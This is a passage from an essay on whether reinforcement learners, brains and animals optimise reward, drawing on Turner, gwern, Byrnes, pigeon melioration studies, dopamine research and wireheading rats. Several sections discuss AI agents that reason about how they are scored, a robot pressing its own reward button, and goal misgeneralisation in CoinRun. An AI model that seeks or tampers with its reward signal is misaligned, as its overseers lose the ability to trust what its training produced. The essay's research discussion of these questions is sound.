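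*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to work out when training would favour agents that think about reward. On each task, the agent either reasons about how it will be scored or relies on a skill specific to that task, and either method can in principle reach a perfect score. On a single task, training favours reasoning about the score if it starts out more effective and the task skill doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster than the task skill. Adding more varied tasks can favour it further, because reasoning about the score may carry over from solving mazes to writing sonnets, while a trick for solving mazes does not. With enough variety, this reasoning can become dominant even if it was very rare at first.

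Turner had raised this possibility in a short passage about broad training. The model makes the idea more precise, but assumes that getting better at the task itself doesn't help the agent that reasons about its score. The model still needs to be tested on real systems.

### Planning systems

The most serious objection to Turner concerns systems that plan. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Its network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and averages the results. Suppose the network rates a position at 0.8 because AlphaZero has just won a queen. If the search then finds that the opponent can force checkmate three moves later, that line is worth −1, and AlphaZero plays something else.

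gwern argued that AlphaZero plainly optimises reward. Game-playing programs like it will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes winning more certain, because their reward depends on the result and not the margin. Turner replied that most lines of the search stop before the game ends, and there AlphaZero relies on its network's estimate of the position. That estimate comes from past training and may track something that usually accompanied winning rather than winning itself. gwern answered that a large enough search would reach the end of every game and remove such errors.

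gwern is right about the limit and about the direction in which more search moves AlphaZero. But no search in chess gets anywhere near that limit, so in practice AlphaZero maximises a mixture of real results and learned estimates. Its successor MuZero is further from gwern's description, because it isn't given the rules to search with. It learns its own model of the game, including what reward to expect, and plans inside that model. A larger search finds better plans by the model's lights, but if the model is wrong about the reward, only more training will fix it.

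Planning also removes the protection that the table of pushes seemed to offer, because a planner can choose to press the button without ever having pressed it before. It will press at the first opportunity if its model predicts that pressing will bring a reward of 100, but not if its model has learned that reward comes from rubbish in the bin. Either model could fit its training equally well if nobody had ever pressed the button without any rubbish being binned. AlphaZero searches only legal moves, so none of its plans involves rewriting the score.

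Some of the disagreement comes from using "optimisation target" for both the training algorithm and the policy it produces. The policy gradient is the slope of average reward, so in that sense average reward is the algorithm's target regardless of the policy. The policy's target, if it has one, is whatever its computations steer towards when it acts. The CoinRun agent was trained by an algorithm whose target was coins, but its policy steered towards the end of the level.

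An example from gwern shows that the type of training algorithm doesn't determine the type of policy it produces. A network with no memory learns to pull the left of two levers because that one gives reward. Its trainer then stops training it and swaps the levers, but it keeps pulling the left one. A second network is trained by the same method, but on levers that keep swapping, and it has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, without further training. This second policy responds to reward while it acts, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning. Turner's essay describes the first network well but doesn't rule out the second.

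### Byrnes's agent and the process that edits it

Brains seem to plan too, so it matters what they plan towards. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes divides a planning learner into two parts. One is an agent that understands the world and plans how to get what it desires. The other is a simple process, which he calls a demon, that edits those desires. The demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean. It can only compare how much the agent desired what is happening with how much reward came in.

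If the agent's desire for something is 10 points and the thing brings a reward of −5, the process lowers the desire. The process has no information about what caused the disappointment, so it uses a rule of thumb, such as attributing it to whatever the agent was thinking about. Over time, the agent's desires for things like food, friends and an early night come to match the rewards it has received, at least roughly. Byrnes says that the two parts together make up a reward-maximising agent, but that the agent itself is generally not trying to maximise reward.

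That description slightly overstates what the two parts achieve together. The editing process corrects desires only after a surprise, so it can't correct them for things the agent never does. The whole system may therefore never find the highest reward available, just as the robot may never find its button.

Byrnes's model also suggests why people who learn about their reward circuits don't usually start wanting the reward signal itself, for a reason he calls "Finders Keepers". A child learns that eating sweets brings a reward of 1, and her desire for sweets rises until it predicts that reward exactly. Years later she learns that a certain signal in her brain occurs whenever she eats sweets. The signal predicts the reward just as well, but her desire for sweets already predicts all of it, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and her desire for the signal stays at zero. If she had noticed the sweets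 and the signal together from the start, with a step size of 0.5 for each, the first error of 1 would have raised both desires to 0.5, and she would have ended up wanting both.

Psychologists call this effect blocking. A rat learns to fear a noise that comes before a shock. If a light later comes on with the noise, the rat learns little about the light, because the noise already predicts the shock.

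The first desire lasts only while its predictions hold. If sweets stop tasting good, prediction errors return and the process starts changing the child's desires again. An electrode that delivered far more reward than anything she had felt would also produce a large error and quickly change her desires. So Finders Keepers helps to explain why someone who has never tried the electrode doesn't want it, but gives no reason to think she would stay indifferent after trying it.

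Byrnes accepts that a desire for reward can form. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which someone wants more reward if nothing else is at stake, from a strong one, in which reward is all they care about. His process could produce the weak drive whenever the agent happened to be thinking about the reward itself at the right moment. But food and friendship would also get credit, and the reward signal's timing puts it at a disadvantage if credit goes mainly to things that come slightly before the surprise.

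### A rule that leads away from the maximum

The learners so far may stop short of the highest return, but some learning rules reliably lead away from it. One is melioration, which shifts a learner's choices towards whatever currently gives more reward. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between A and B, and p is the share of its recent choices that were A. Choosing A gives a reward of 3 − 2p, and choosing B gives 2 − 2p.

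A always pays 1 more than B, whatever p is, so the learner keeps shifting towards A until it chooses nothing else. Its average earnings are:

p(3 − 2p) + (1 − p)(2 − 2p) = 2 − p

The learner would get an average reward of 2 per choice if it always chose B, 1.5 if it split its choices evenly, and only 1 if it always chose A. Each shift towards A, the option with the higher immediate reward, lowers this average, and the learner ends up always choosing A, the worst outcome. Eating sweets before dinner may be similar, if the sweets are always more tempting than the meal but spoil the appetite for both.

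The loss from choosing A is easy to miss because it comes later. If "recent" means the last ten choices, choosing A once gives an extra 1 immediately, but it also raises p by 0.1 for the next ten choices. This lowers the reward for each of them by 0.2, or 2 in total.

Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on the discount factor, γ. When γ is 0.9, the later losses have a present value of about 1.17, more than the gain of 1, so choosing B every time gives the highest return and choosing A every time gives the lowest. When γ is 0.8, the losses have a present value of only about 0.71, so choosing A every time gives the highest return.

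Q-learning can make the meliorating choice even when γ is 0.9. If the table treats every choice as the same situation, it has two entries, one for A and one for B. Its estimate of future reward is the same after either choice, so the entries differ only by A's immediate advantage of 1, and the learner chooses A. This can persist even if the learner explores forever and shrinks its steps correctly, because the theorem also assumes that the description of each situation includes everything that affects what happens next. A table that recorded the last ten choices would have 1,024 situations and 2,048 entries, and with enough exploration the learner would come to choose B.

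### What the pigeons did

Richard Herrnstein's work on pigeons made melioration a serious hypothesis about animals. In an experiment he published in 1961, three hungry pigeons could peck at either of two keys. Food became available at each key at irregular intervals and stayed available until the bird next pecked that key. Herrnstein varied how the food was divided between the keys but kept the maximum total at 40 deliveries an hour. To discourage the birds from alternating, he made pecks ineffective for 1.5 seconds after each switch.

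The birds divided their pecks between the keys in roughly the same proportions as the food they received from each, a pattern called the matching law. For example, when one key offered food every 2.25 minutes on average and the other every 4.5 minutes, the first supplied two-thirds of the food and received about two-thirds of the pecks.

Melioration would explain it. A bird that split its time evenly between those two keys would get about 53 deliveries per hour spent at the first and 27 per hour spent at the second, so it would shift towards the first. Once it spends two-thirds of its time at the first key, each key gives 40 deliveries per hour spent at it, and the bird has no reason to shift further.

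But maximisation explains the result almost as well. Food waits at each key until the bird collects it, so a bird that visits both fairly often gets nearly all 40 deliveries an hour, however it divides the rest of its time. It therefore loses almost no food by matching. Some researchers took this to mean that pigeons maximise their food and that matching is a by-product.

To separate the two explanations, Herrnstein and Gene Heyman used a different pair of keys in 1979. One still made food available after an interval and held it, while the other delivered food after a varying number of pecks. To get the most food, a bird should have worked mainly at the second key, where only pecking brought food closer, and occasionally pecked the first to collect any food that was waiting. The four pigeons in the study came close to matching instead. Herrnstein and Heyman estimated that the birds got about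 60 fewer food deliveries an hour as a result.

William Vaughan tested melioration more directly in 1981. He made the rate of food at each key depend on how the bird had divided its time over the previous few minutes, much as the payoffs depend on p in the example above. He set the rates so that birds that shifted their time towards the key with the higher rate of food would go from getting plenty of food overall to getting much less. The birds did shift, and they stayed at the division of time that gave them less food.

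Howard Rachlin and other defenders of maximisation replied that pigeons may value leisure as well as food. Pecking fast at a key that delivers food after a certain number of pecks is hard work, so a bird that gives up some food for an easier hour could still be maximising the combined value of food and leisure. This is a reasonable answer to the 1979 result if someone can measure the value of leisure to a pigeon without looking at the choices the theory is supposed to explain. Otherwise no choice could count against it, which is also the problem with Collman's suggestion about reward in the moment. The reply is less convincing against Vaughan's result, because both of his keys made food available after a period of time rather than a number of pecks.

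### Judging a learner by a maximum it does not seek

Vaughan's pigeons got less food than they could have, but that doesn't show that they were misaligned with their reward. If they learn by melioration, no amount of further practice on the same keys would bring them closer to the maximum. The maximum is then an unimplemented incentive, and their distance from it reflects how Vaughan set the rates more than any goal of theirs. They also fail the first part of Collman's two-part test, since nobody who knew their learning rule would expect them to maximise their food, even with unlimited experience.

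Turner's rubbish-collecting robot may never press the button, but only because it never tries it. If it did, its learning rule would lead it to keep pressing. Unlike a meliorating pigeon, the robot would probably come to maximise reward if it explored more widely, so knowing the highest available reward helps predict what it could become and gives the trainer a reason to keep the button out of reach. The robot isn't defective for leaving the button alone, since the trainer wanted a tidy floor.

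If an engineer wants the highest total and builds the Q-learner with two entries, it will earn half of what she intended because her table leaves out p. She can fix this by letting the learner see its last ten choices. The learner isn't pursuing a rival aim that she needs to train out of it.

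## How far do reward signals explain what people and animals do?

Vaughan could calculate how much food his pigeons were missing because he controlled the feeders. Nobody can calculate how much reward a person misses in a day without first finding the signal that rewards people and then showing that it is what shapes their behaviour. Neuroscientists have a good candidate for the signal, but it doesn't seem to be the only thing that shapes behaviour.

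### Where the steering system might be

In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), another chapter of his series on brain-like AI, Byrnes says he thinks reward comes from the brain's Steering Subsystem. This is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates things like hunger and body temperature. The rest of the brain is the Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) and the striatum (a deeper region that receives a lot of dopamine). Its regions "learn from scratch", meaning that their output is useless at first and becomes useful only through experience. He estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain.

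The Steering Subsystem holds the instincts of the species. When an animal is underfed, for example, the subsystem makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and cuts back on growth and fertility. Byrnes suggests, admitting that he is oversimplifying, that people and squirrels have roughly similar learning machinery but end up with different interests because a human brainstem rewards high social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts in the autumn. The Steering Subsystem can also act without teaching the animal anything. Mice seem to have an inborn circuit that makes them run when a dark shape grows in the upper part of their view. Such a shape is often a bird, which could kill a mouse before it learned to run by trial and error.

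This division gives inner alignment a more exact meaning. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt or electrodes, so it relies on the Learning Subsystem to estimate how much reward each plan would bring. *The technical alignment problem* counts an agent as inner-aligned when these estimates match the reward the plans would bring. By that definition, the woman who turns down the electrode is misaligned with her innate drives, because the current would bring her a lot of reward but her value function rates the plan low. She may know what the current would do, but that knowledge belongs to her model of the world, and learning a fact doesn't by itself make a plan attractive. Being misaligned in this sense means only that her estimate is inaccurate, which is less serious than failing to do what she should. Outer alignment doesn't apply to her, since she has no designer.

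Byrnes presents all this as a hypothesis in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series halfway point*. A researcher who had proposed something similar in 2016 praised it in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. The hypothesis resembles the "triune brain", a popular theory of the 1960s and 70s in which evolution added a thinking cortex on top of a reptile's brain. Neuroscientists have rejected that theory, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of every layer. Byrnes agrees with them, and thinks both subsystems in his hypothesis are at least half a billion years old and have grown side by side.

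It is less clear whether Byrnes draws the line between the two in the right place. He puts the amygdala, a region best known for its role in fear, among the parts that learn from scratch. But when Cory Root and colleagues silenced one part of the amygdala in mice in 2014, the mice stopped avoiding a chemical from fox droppings, which mice normally avoid without learning to. Anthony Zador argued more broadly, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), that genes wire up much of an animal's behaviour before it has any experience. In Byrnes's favour, Margaret Livingstone's laboratory found that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face didn't develop the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces. Byrnes could reclassify part of the amygdala and keep the rest of his account, but he would have to change much more if the cortex turned out to contain many inborn goals.

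### Dopamine and surprise

The best candidate for a reward-based teaching signal is the dopamine response described earlier. Wolfram Schultz recorded it in monkeys that received drops of juice after a light or a sound. As the monkeys learned, the response moved from the juice to the light or sound. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the prediction error in the textbook update rule behaves the same way.

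The example of the dog and its biscuits shows why the response moves. After three biscuits, the dog's estimate on hearing "sit" was 0.875. Just before the word, its estimate is close to 0, because it can't tell when its owner is about to speak. The word itself brings no biscuit, but it raises the estimate to 0.875, which produces an error of about 0.875 when γ is close to 1. When the biscuit follows, the error is only 0.125, so most of the error now occurs at the word instead of at the biscuit.

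Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained rats to expect sugar water after one cue, then added a second cue. Rats normally learn little about the second cue because the first already predicts the sugar water, an effect called blocking. But when the researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the second cue too, as if the sugar water had surprised them. This is good evidence for Turner's claim that the brain grades behaviour and reinforces some of it.

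### Learning to repeat an action, whatever it brings

Habits are the main reason to doubt that reward does all the teaching. In one common account, a habit is an action with a high stored value, because it has often paid in the past. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, instead modelled a habit as a tendency that grows whenever the animal does something, whether or not it pays. In simplified form, the strength H of the habit of taking action a in situation s changes like this each time the animal takes it:

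H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1 − H(s, a)]

The habits of doing anything else in that situation fade towards 0. The term in brackets is an error in predicting the action, and it doesn't include reward. With α at 0.5, the dog's habit of sitting reaches 0.875 after three sits, the same as its estimate of the biscuit after three biscuits. If the owner withholds the biscuit when the dog sits a fourth time, its estimate of the biscuit falls to about 0.44, but its habit of sitting rises to about 0.94.

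That would explain why a trained dog may go on sitting long after the biscuits stop. The model also reproduces a standard result in rats. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. A rat with a little training then presses less, while one with a lot of training often keeps pressing.

Brains seem to contain a teaching signal of about this kind. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. They found that dopamine in the lower front part of the striatum followed reward in the usual way. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the opposite side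 of its body, and this response shrank as the mouse learned the task. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response again. Giving the mouse a bigger or smaller drink than expected made no significant difference to the response in the tail.

The researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail just as a mouse made its choice. Over a session, the mouse became more likely to repeat that choice, but the light didn't bias the choice on that trial. Mice also didn't come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation. So this dopamine seems able to train a mouse without the mouse liking or seeking it. At least one teaching signal in the brain therefore makes no sense as an objective, because to maximise it a mouse would have to keep doing things it didn't expect to do, which is the opposite of what the signal trains.

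Greenstreet and colleagues also found that the system depends on reward. In their computer model, a learner that only repeats its past choices never masters the task, because it starts out choosing at random and continues to do so. If a second, reward-driven system finds the right choices, the repeating system speeds up learning and gradually takes over. The mice fitted this pattern. Switching off cells in the tail had little effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once a mouse was choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

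The study supports the theory's main predictions, as the neuroscientist Rafal Bogacz told The Transmitter in *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*. But many of its tests used only four to ten mice, and dopamine in the same region also responds to threats. An earlier mouse study, *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior*, also found no sign of a reward prediction error in that part of the striatum, but it linked the dopamine to the tones instead of the movement. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine elsewhere in rats' striatum tracked errors in predicting both rewards and cues that had no value. Dopamine may therefore help animals learn which events follow others before those events matter to them.

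Reward still influences habits to some extent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue prompts an action that once earned food. Letting people eat their fill of the food didn't weaken the action, but making the food very unpleasant did. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes one habit-like pattern in people that stored values explain best. Both kinds of learning probably happen at once.

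Suppose the water moves to the other port and a well-trained mouse keeps going to the old one. The mouse is losing reward, but it may not be pursuing anything else. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, steered towards the end of the level. Calling the mouse misaligned with its reward would treat the lack of a current goal as a wrong goal.

### Does the brain add everything up?

Even when people and animals learn from reward, their brains may not measure it on a single scale. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can work out what an orange is worth compared with a car, but they doubt that it normally does. A very thirsty person can choose the orange, and someone who has to get across town can choose the car, without working out what both are worth.

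People could instead choose by simple rules, such as comparing options on one feature and going on to the next only if the first doesn't settle it. Suppose someone looking for a flat takes the cheaper one unless the rents are within £50 of each other, in which case she takes the larger. Flat A costs £900 and is small, B costs £940 and is medium-sized, and C costs £980 and is large. She prefers B to A and C to B, but she also prefers A to C, because their rents are £80 apart. No way of assigning a value to each flat fits all three choices, so she can't be said to have missed the flat she values most.

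Much of the evidence for a common scale of value comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes where many cells fire more for options that an animal prefers. Hayden and Niv reply that this activity might reflect attention, movement planning or vigour, which also increase when the options are better. They also warn that the reasoning can be circular, since experimenters infer value from choices and could then explain any choice, such as an apple after an orange, by supposing that the values had changed.

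*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, a 2020 study, found that weak electrical stimulation of this region shifted monkeys' choices between juices as if it had raised the value of the juice on offer. This is evidence that value signals in the region influence choice. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can make simple choices without the region when they have already experienced what the options are worth. The brain probably does compare values in some tasks, especially between similar goods such as two juices. That doesn't show that it has a common scale for cake and a hot bath, or that it adds up the value of a person's whole day.

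### Rats that could reward themselves

Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment comes closest to showing that an animal will maximise reward if given the means. They implanted electrodes in fifteen rats, let each one press a lever for current, and later turned the current off to see whether the rat would keep pressing. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, spent at least three-quarters of the time pressing when the current was on and less than a quarter when it was off. One pressed about 7,500 times in twelve hours. Rats with electrodes in some other places showed no such effect or avoided the current.

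The electric current met no bodily need, so the rats were not pressing the lever for any of the things that normally come with reward. They had found a way to get reinforcement directly, and they kept using it. But they had all felt the current before they started to seek it. The experiment supports the prediction that an electrode will create a strong desire in an animal that has tried it, but it doesn't show whether a rat that understood what the lever did but had never felt the current would have sought it.

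In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for electrical current to the brain. Some of the rats chose the current and starved. A year earlier, Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer had let rats press for current around the clock with food always available. Those rats pressed for weeks and still ate enough to keep their weight up.

The rats that starved were poor maximisers of reward, unless they gave later reward very little weight. A rat that spent ten minutes of its hour on food would have lived to collect far more current than one that died within weeks. The rats' behaviour fits a system that chooses whatever attracts it most at each moment.

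### A taste that turned from bad to good

The salt experiment mentioned earlier, which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, separates past reward from present reward. One lever slid out of the wall shortly before a tube delivered sugar solution into a rat's mouth, and another slid out before the rat received a salt solution several times stronger than seawater. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and shrank away from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that depleted their sodium, which they had never lacked before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever, even though the tube delivered no salt during this test.

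A stored value of past reward would have changed only once they tasted the salt again, and then only gradually. With a learning rate α of 0.5, a first taste worth +1 would raise a value of −1 only to 0. Planning alone doesn't explain their behaviour either. A planner could predict that the lever meant salt, but it would still value salt based on the same unpleasant mouthfuls.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* suggests that parts of the brain's Learning Subsystem predict what a plan would do to the body, such as whether it would involve eating salt or tensing up, rather than storing the plan's value. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these predictions with the body's current needs to decide how desirable the plan is. During the experiment, the prediction "salt is coming" stays the same, but the weight the Steering Subsystem gives it changes from negative to positive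 without new learning. In Byrnes's terms, this keeps the rats inner-aligned when their needs change, whereas an animal that relied on stored values would have outdated ones until it tried the salt again.

This also helps answer Collman, who couldn't see how to measure reward in the moment except by the action it led to. The experimenters could use the sodium in the rats' bodies to predict the change before the rats did anything. So evidence could refute a claim about reward in the moment, at least for salt.

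But the rats' behaviour doesn't show that they were maximising present reward. In training, they got the solution whatever they did, so nibbling the lever or backing away from it didn't change how much they got. They approached the lever because they wanted what it signalled, even though approaching it gained them nothing. A rat maximising its lifetime reward would even have some reason to stay short of sodium so that salt kept tasting good, just as Turner would have to stay hungry to keep his sugar circuit active.

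### Turning down the electrode

Byrnes thinks almost everyone has the weak wireheading drive described earlier, and almost nobody has the strong one, in which reward is all that matters. He bases this on equating the drive with hedonism, but he isn't sure that is right, since pleasure may not correspond neatly to the brain's reward signal. Besides blocking and timing, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives another possible reason why the strong drive is rare. The brain may credit reward to simple sensations, such as the taste of a sweet, more readily than to abstract ideas, such as a signal in one's own head. Byrnes says he is still confused about how this would work.

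Reward may also play a part in the refusal itself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that people have an inborn "Approval Reward", which responds when they believe that someone they admire thinks well or badly of them. He thinks pride and self-image grow out of it. A woman who imagines herself wired to a machine while her friends look on might feel ashamed. That shame would be a negative reward for the thought, and it could outweigh a positive reward she has never felt. The circuit behind Approval Reward is Byrnes's guess, and nobody has found it. If he is right, her refusal shows that the electrode's reward didn't decide the matter, but it doesn't show that reward played no part.

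A few patients have had a similar electrode. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted one deep in her brain to treat chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and she came to spend whole days stimulating herself while neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back. One case doesn't show what most people would do. Her behaviour seems similar to that of Olds and Milner's rats, except that she sometimes wanted it to stop, which suggests that even then she cared about more than reward.

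Most of the evidence about people comes from asking them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give someone any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank, believing it was real. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. When Dan Weijers asked students Nozick's question in a 2014 study, 84% said they would refuse.

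Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and to say whether they would leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. If people mainly wanted contact with reality, most should have left for the life in Monaco. De Brigard's explanation was that people prefer to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real.

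Other surveys also found that people's answers depend on how the question is framed. Weijers described a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and half in reality, so that neither was the default, and respondents split almost evenly on which he should choose. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that about three in ten people would enter the machine, but about half would take a pill that improved their experiences without putting them in a tank.

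The status-quo effect makes refusals poor evidence that people value reality, but it doesn't make them evidence that people want as much pleasure as possible. Students who stayed in the machine and gave up Monaco preferred to keep the life they knew, as did those who refused to enter the machine, though in both cases the alternative was presumably more pleasant. All the surveys share two weaknesses. Nobody had to live with their answer, and the machine offers pleasant experiences of writing a novel or meeting a friend rather than electrical stimulation of the reward circuit.

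### When wanting something means being rewarded by it

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory of desire implies that the woman who refuses the electrode isn't misaligned with her reward system. Philosophers have usually defined desire by what it makes people do or by what gives them pleasure. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Schroeder argued that both are typical effects of desire, and he defined desire itself in terms of reward. Roughly, a person wants something to be the case for its own sake if thinking or perceiving that it is the case tends to contribute to the brain's reward signal.

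There are some good arguments against older definitions of desire, which tie it to action or pleasure. Someone can want a committee to decide in her favour without her interfering, and she would defeat that desire by acting on it. People can also want things that bring them no pleasure, as Berridge's separation of wanting from liking suggests.

On this theory, if the woman loves her dog for its own sake, then seeing that it is well contributes to her reward signal. She wants the dog to be well. She doesn't want the signal, any more than someone who weighs herself wants the needle to move. An electrode that produced the signal wouldn't satisfy any of her desires, because she wouldn't perceive that anything she cares about had happened. Her basic desires can't diverge from her reward system, because that system is what makes them desires. She can still act in ways that serve those desires badly,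 for instance out of habit or because she is wrong about what her dog needs.

One objection is that this gets rid of misalignment by definition, much as Collman did by saying that a steering system's objective is whatever it produces. Schroeder can answer that his claim is a discovery about what desires are, like the discovery that water is H₂O, and that it could turn out to be false. Critics reply that a creature that planned, hoped and felt disappointed but never learned from reward would still seem to want things. If it did want them, reward may be how our brains happen to produce desires rather than what desires are.

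Addiction is another difficulty. Drugs such as cocaine raise dopamine whatever the user thinks of them, so the theory seems to imply that addicts enormously want the drug for its own sake, which many addicts deny. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder answer, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), that the drug distorts the learning signal, which makes the pull towards it much stronger than the desire. This is plausible, but then the strength of the signal is no longer a straightforward guide to how much a person wants something. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum creates a similar problem. It reinforces behaviour, but it would be absurd to say that a mouse wants whatever turn it didn't expect to make. Schroeder would have to count only those teaching signals that respond to reward, and then explain what makes them different without appealing to what the animal wants.

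Even if Schroeder is right, he and Turner are partly talking about different things. Turner compared a person's values with the inborn part of the reward system. Schroeder's reward system also includes connections a person has picked up during her life, such as the one between her dog's health and her dopamine. Her love for the dog can therefore match her current reward system and still go well beyond the drives she was born with.

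In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considered whether designers should build AI systems to promote people's reward functions rather than their desires or preferences. He found some reason to think that this would help people live good lives, but also a lot of uncertainty, because psychologists and philosophers haven't settled how human reward works or how it relates to what people value. If Schroeder is right, reward and basic desire are more closely related than Butlin's question suggests. If Byrnes is right, a system that served only a person's innate drives might offer her food and admiration and ignore the novel she is trying to finish. If its goal were applied literally, it would also offer her the electrode, unless its designers counted reward only when it comes from the things that normally trigger it.

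## Can an animal be misaligned with evolution?

Natural selection shaped people's innate drives, so if we judge a person by those drives, we may wonder whether fitness is the real standard. If fitness is a standard for animals, it should also apply to behaviour that involves no reward, such as insects circling a lamp.

Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects around lamps in a Costa Rican forest and used reflective markers to track dragonflies and moths in a laboratory. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it. On a scale from −1 (back tilted directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it), the four main groups scored between 0.79 and 0.84, while dragonflies in the dark scored 0.17. The recordings fit neither the older theory that insects fly towards a lamp as if it were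 a gap in the leaves nor the one that they mistake it for the moon and steer by it.

Biologists already knew of a reflex that turns an insect's back towards the brightest part of its view. At night the brightest part used to be the sky, so the reflex kept the insect upright. If a lamp is to its left, the insect banks left, and the lift from its wings pulls it round in a circle. If it flies away from the lamp, it tips backwards, climbs and loses speed. If it flies over the lamp, it turns upside down and dives.

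Fabian and colleagues tested this by shining ultraviolet light onto a white sheet. Insects flipped over and crashed when the sheet lay on the ground, but flew along beneath it without gathering when it hung overhead. The researchers also switched between two lamps while insects were circling. An insect that used the lamp as a compass should have kept it on the same side of its body, but in 25 of 37 recordings the insect began circling the other way. A simulated insect with little more than the reflex reproduced the circles, climbs and dives.

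The reflex doesn't explain everything. Vinegar flies ignored the lamps, as did the oleander hawkmoths in the laboratory. Nobody knows why insects don't tilt towards the moon. The reflex may also do little to draw insects in from far away. In an earlier experiment, only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at it.

Some fixed responses look more purposeful. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a nesting greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled away. She stretches out her neck, places her bill beyond the egg and rolls the egg back to the nest. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she often finishes the movement without it. Geese also retrieve other rounded objects, and some birds prefer an exaggerated trigger to the natural one. Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.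 Its ancestors never encountered such an egg, so a preference for bigger ones presumably did them little harm.

### What is the reflex for?

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effect theory of function in the 1980s and 1990s. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that led selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors to survive, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, because function depends on ancestry and not on what the heart does now. A trait can therefore fail at its function, whereas a system can't fail at its objective if, as Collman defines it, the objective is whatever behaviour the system produces.

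There are at least three things one might say about the moth at the lamp.

- It is malfunctioning. This requires something to be wrong with the reflex itself, as there would be if a damaged eye made the moth tilt at random. But moths at a lamp turn their backs to it quite accurately.
- It is working normally in the wrong surroundings. This requires that the reflex kept its ancestors upright only because the sky was the brightest thing around. The overhead sheet is good evidence for that, since flight became normal once the light came from where the sky would be.
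- It is misaligned. This requires something that the moth pursues and something else that it was supposed to pursue.

It is hard to say what rival goal a moth near a lamp would have, because it doesn't fly straight at the lamp as if it wanted to reach it. It does keep its back to the light, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but this doesn't direct it towards any place. The moth's case is closer to an ordinary loss of skill, because it loses its ability to fly properly, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to reach the wrong place.

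The second description fits best, but whether the moth is failing at anything depends on how one describes the reflex's function. Philosophers have had the same argument about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things and will swallow a pellet rolled past them. Neander held that the frog's visual system is for detecting small, dark, moving things, so the frog has detected the pellet correctly. Millikan held that it is for detecting food, so the frog has made a mistake. In the moth's ancestors, the reflex both turned the back to the brightest region and kept the body upright. The moth at the lamp is doing it perfectly if the reflex is for turning the back to the brightest region, but failing if it is for staying upright.

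A more radical objection is that history shouldn't matter this much. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a moth, the copy's reflex would have no function on this theory, even though the copy would fly just as well as the original. Defenders accept this odd result because they think alternative theories, which look only at what a trait does now, are worse at explaining how a trait can fail.

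### The best reward for a limited learner

Most animals do learn from reward, and selection shaped the signals they learn from. Reinforcement-learning theory has little to say about this. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out that it leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified. In 2010 they and Jonathan Sorg developed an answer in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, which treats the choice of a reward as a search for fitness. For a learner A, the best reward is:

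r*(A) = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

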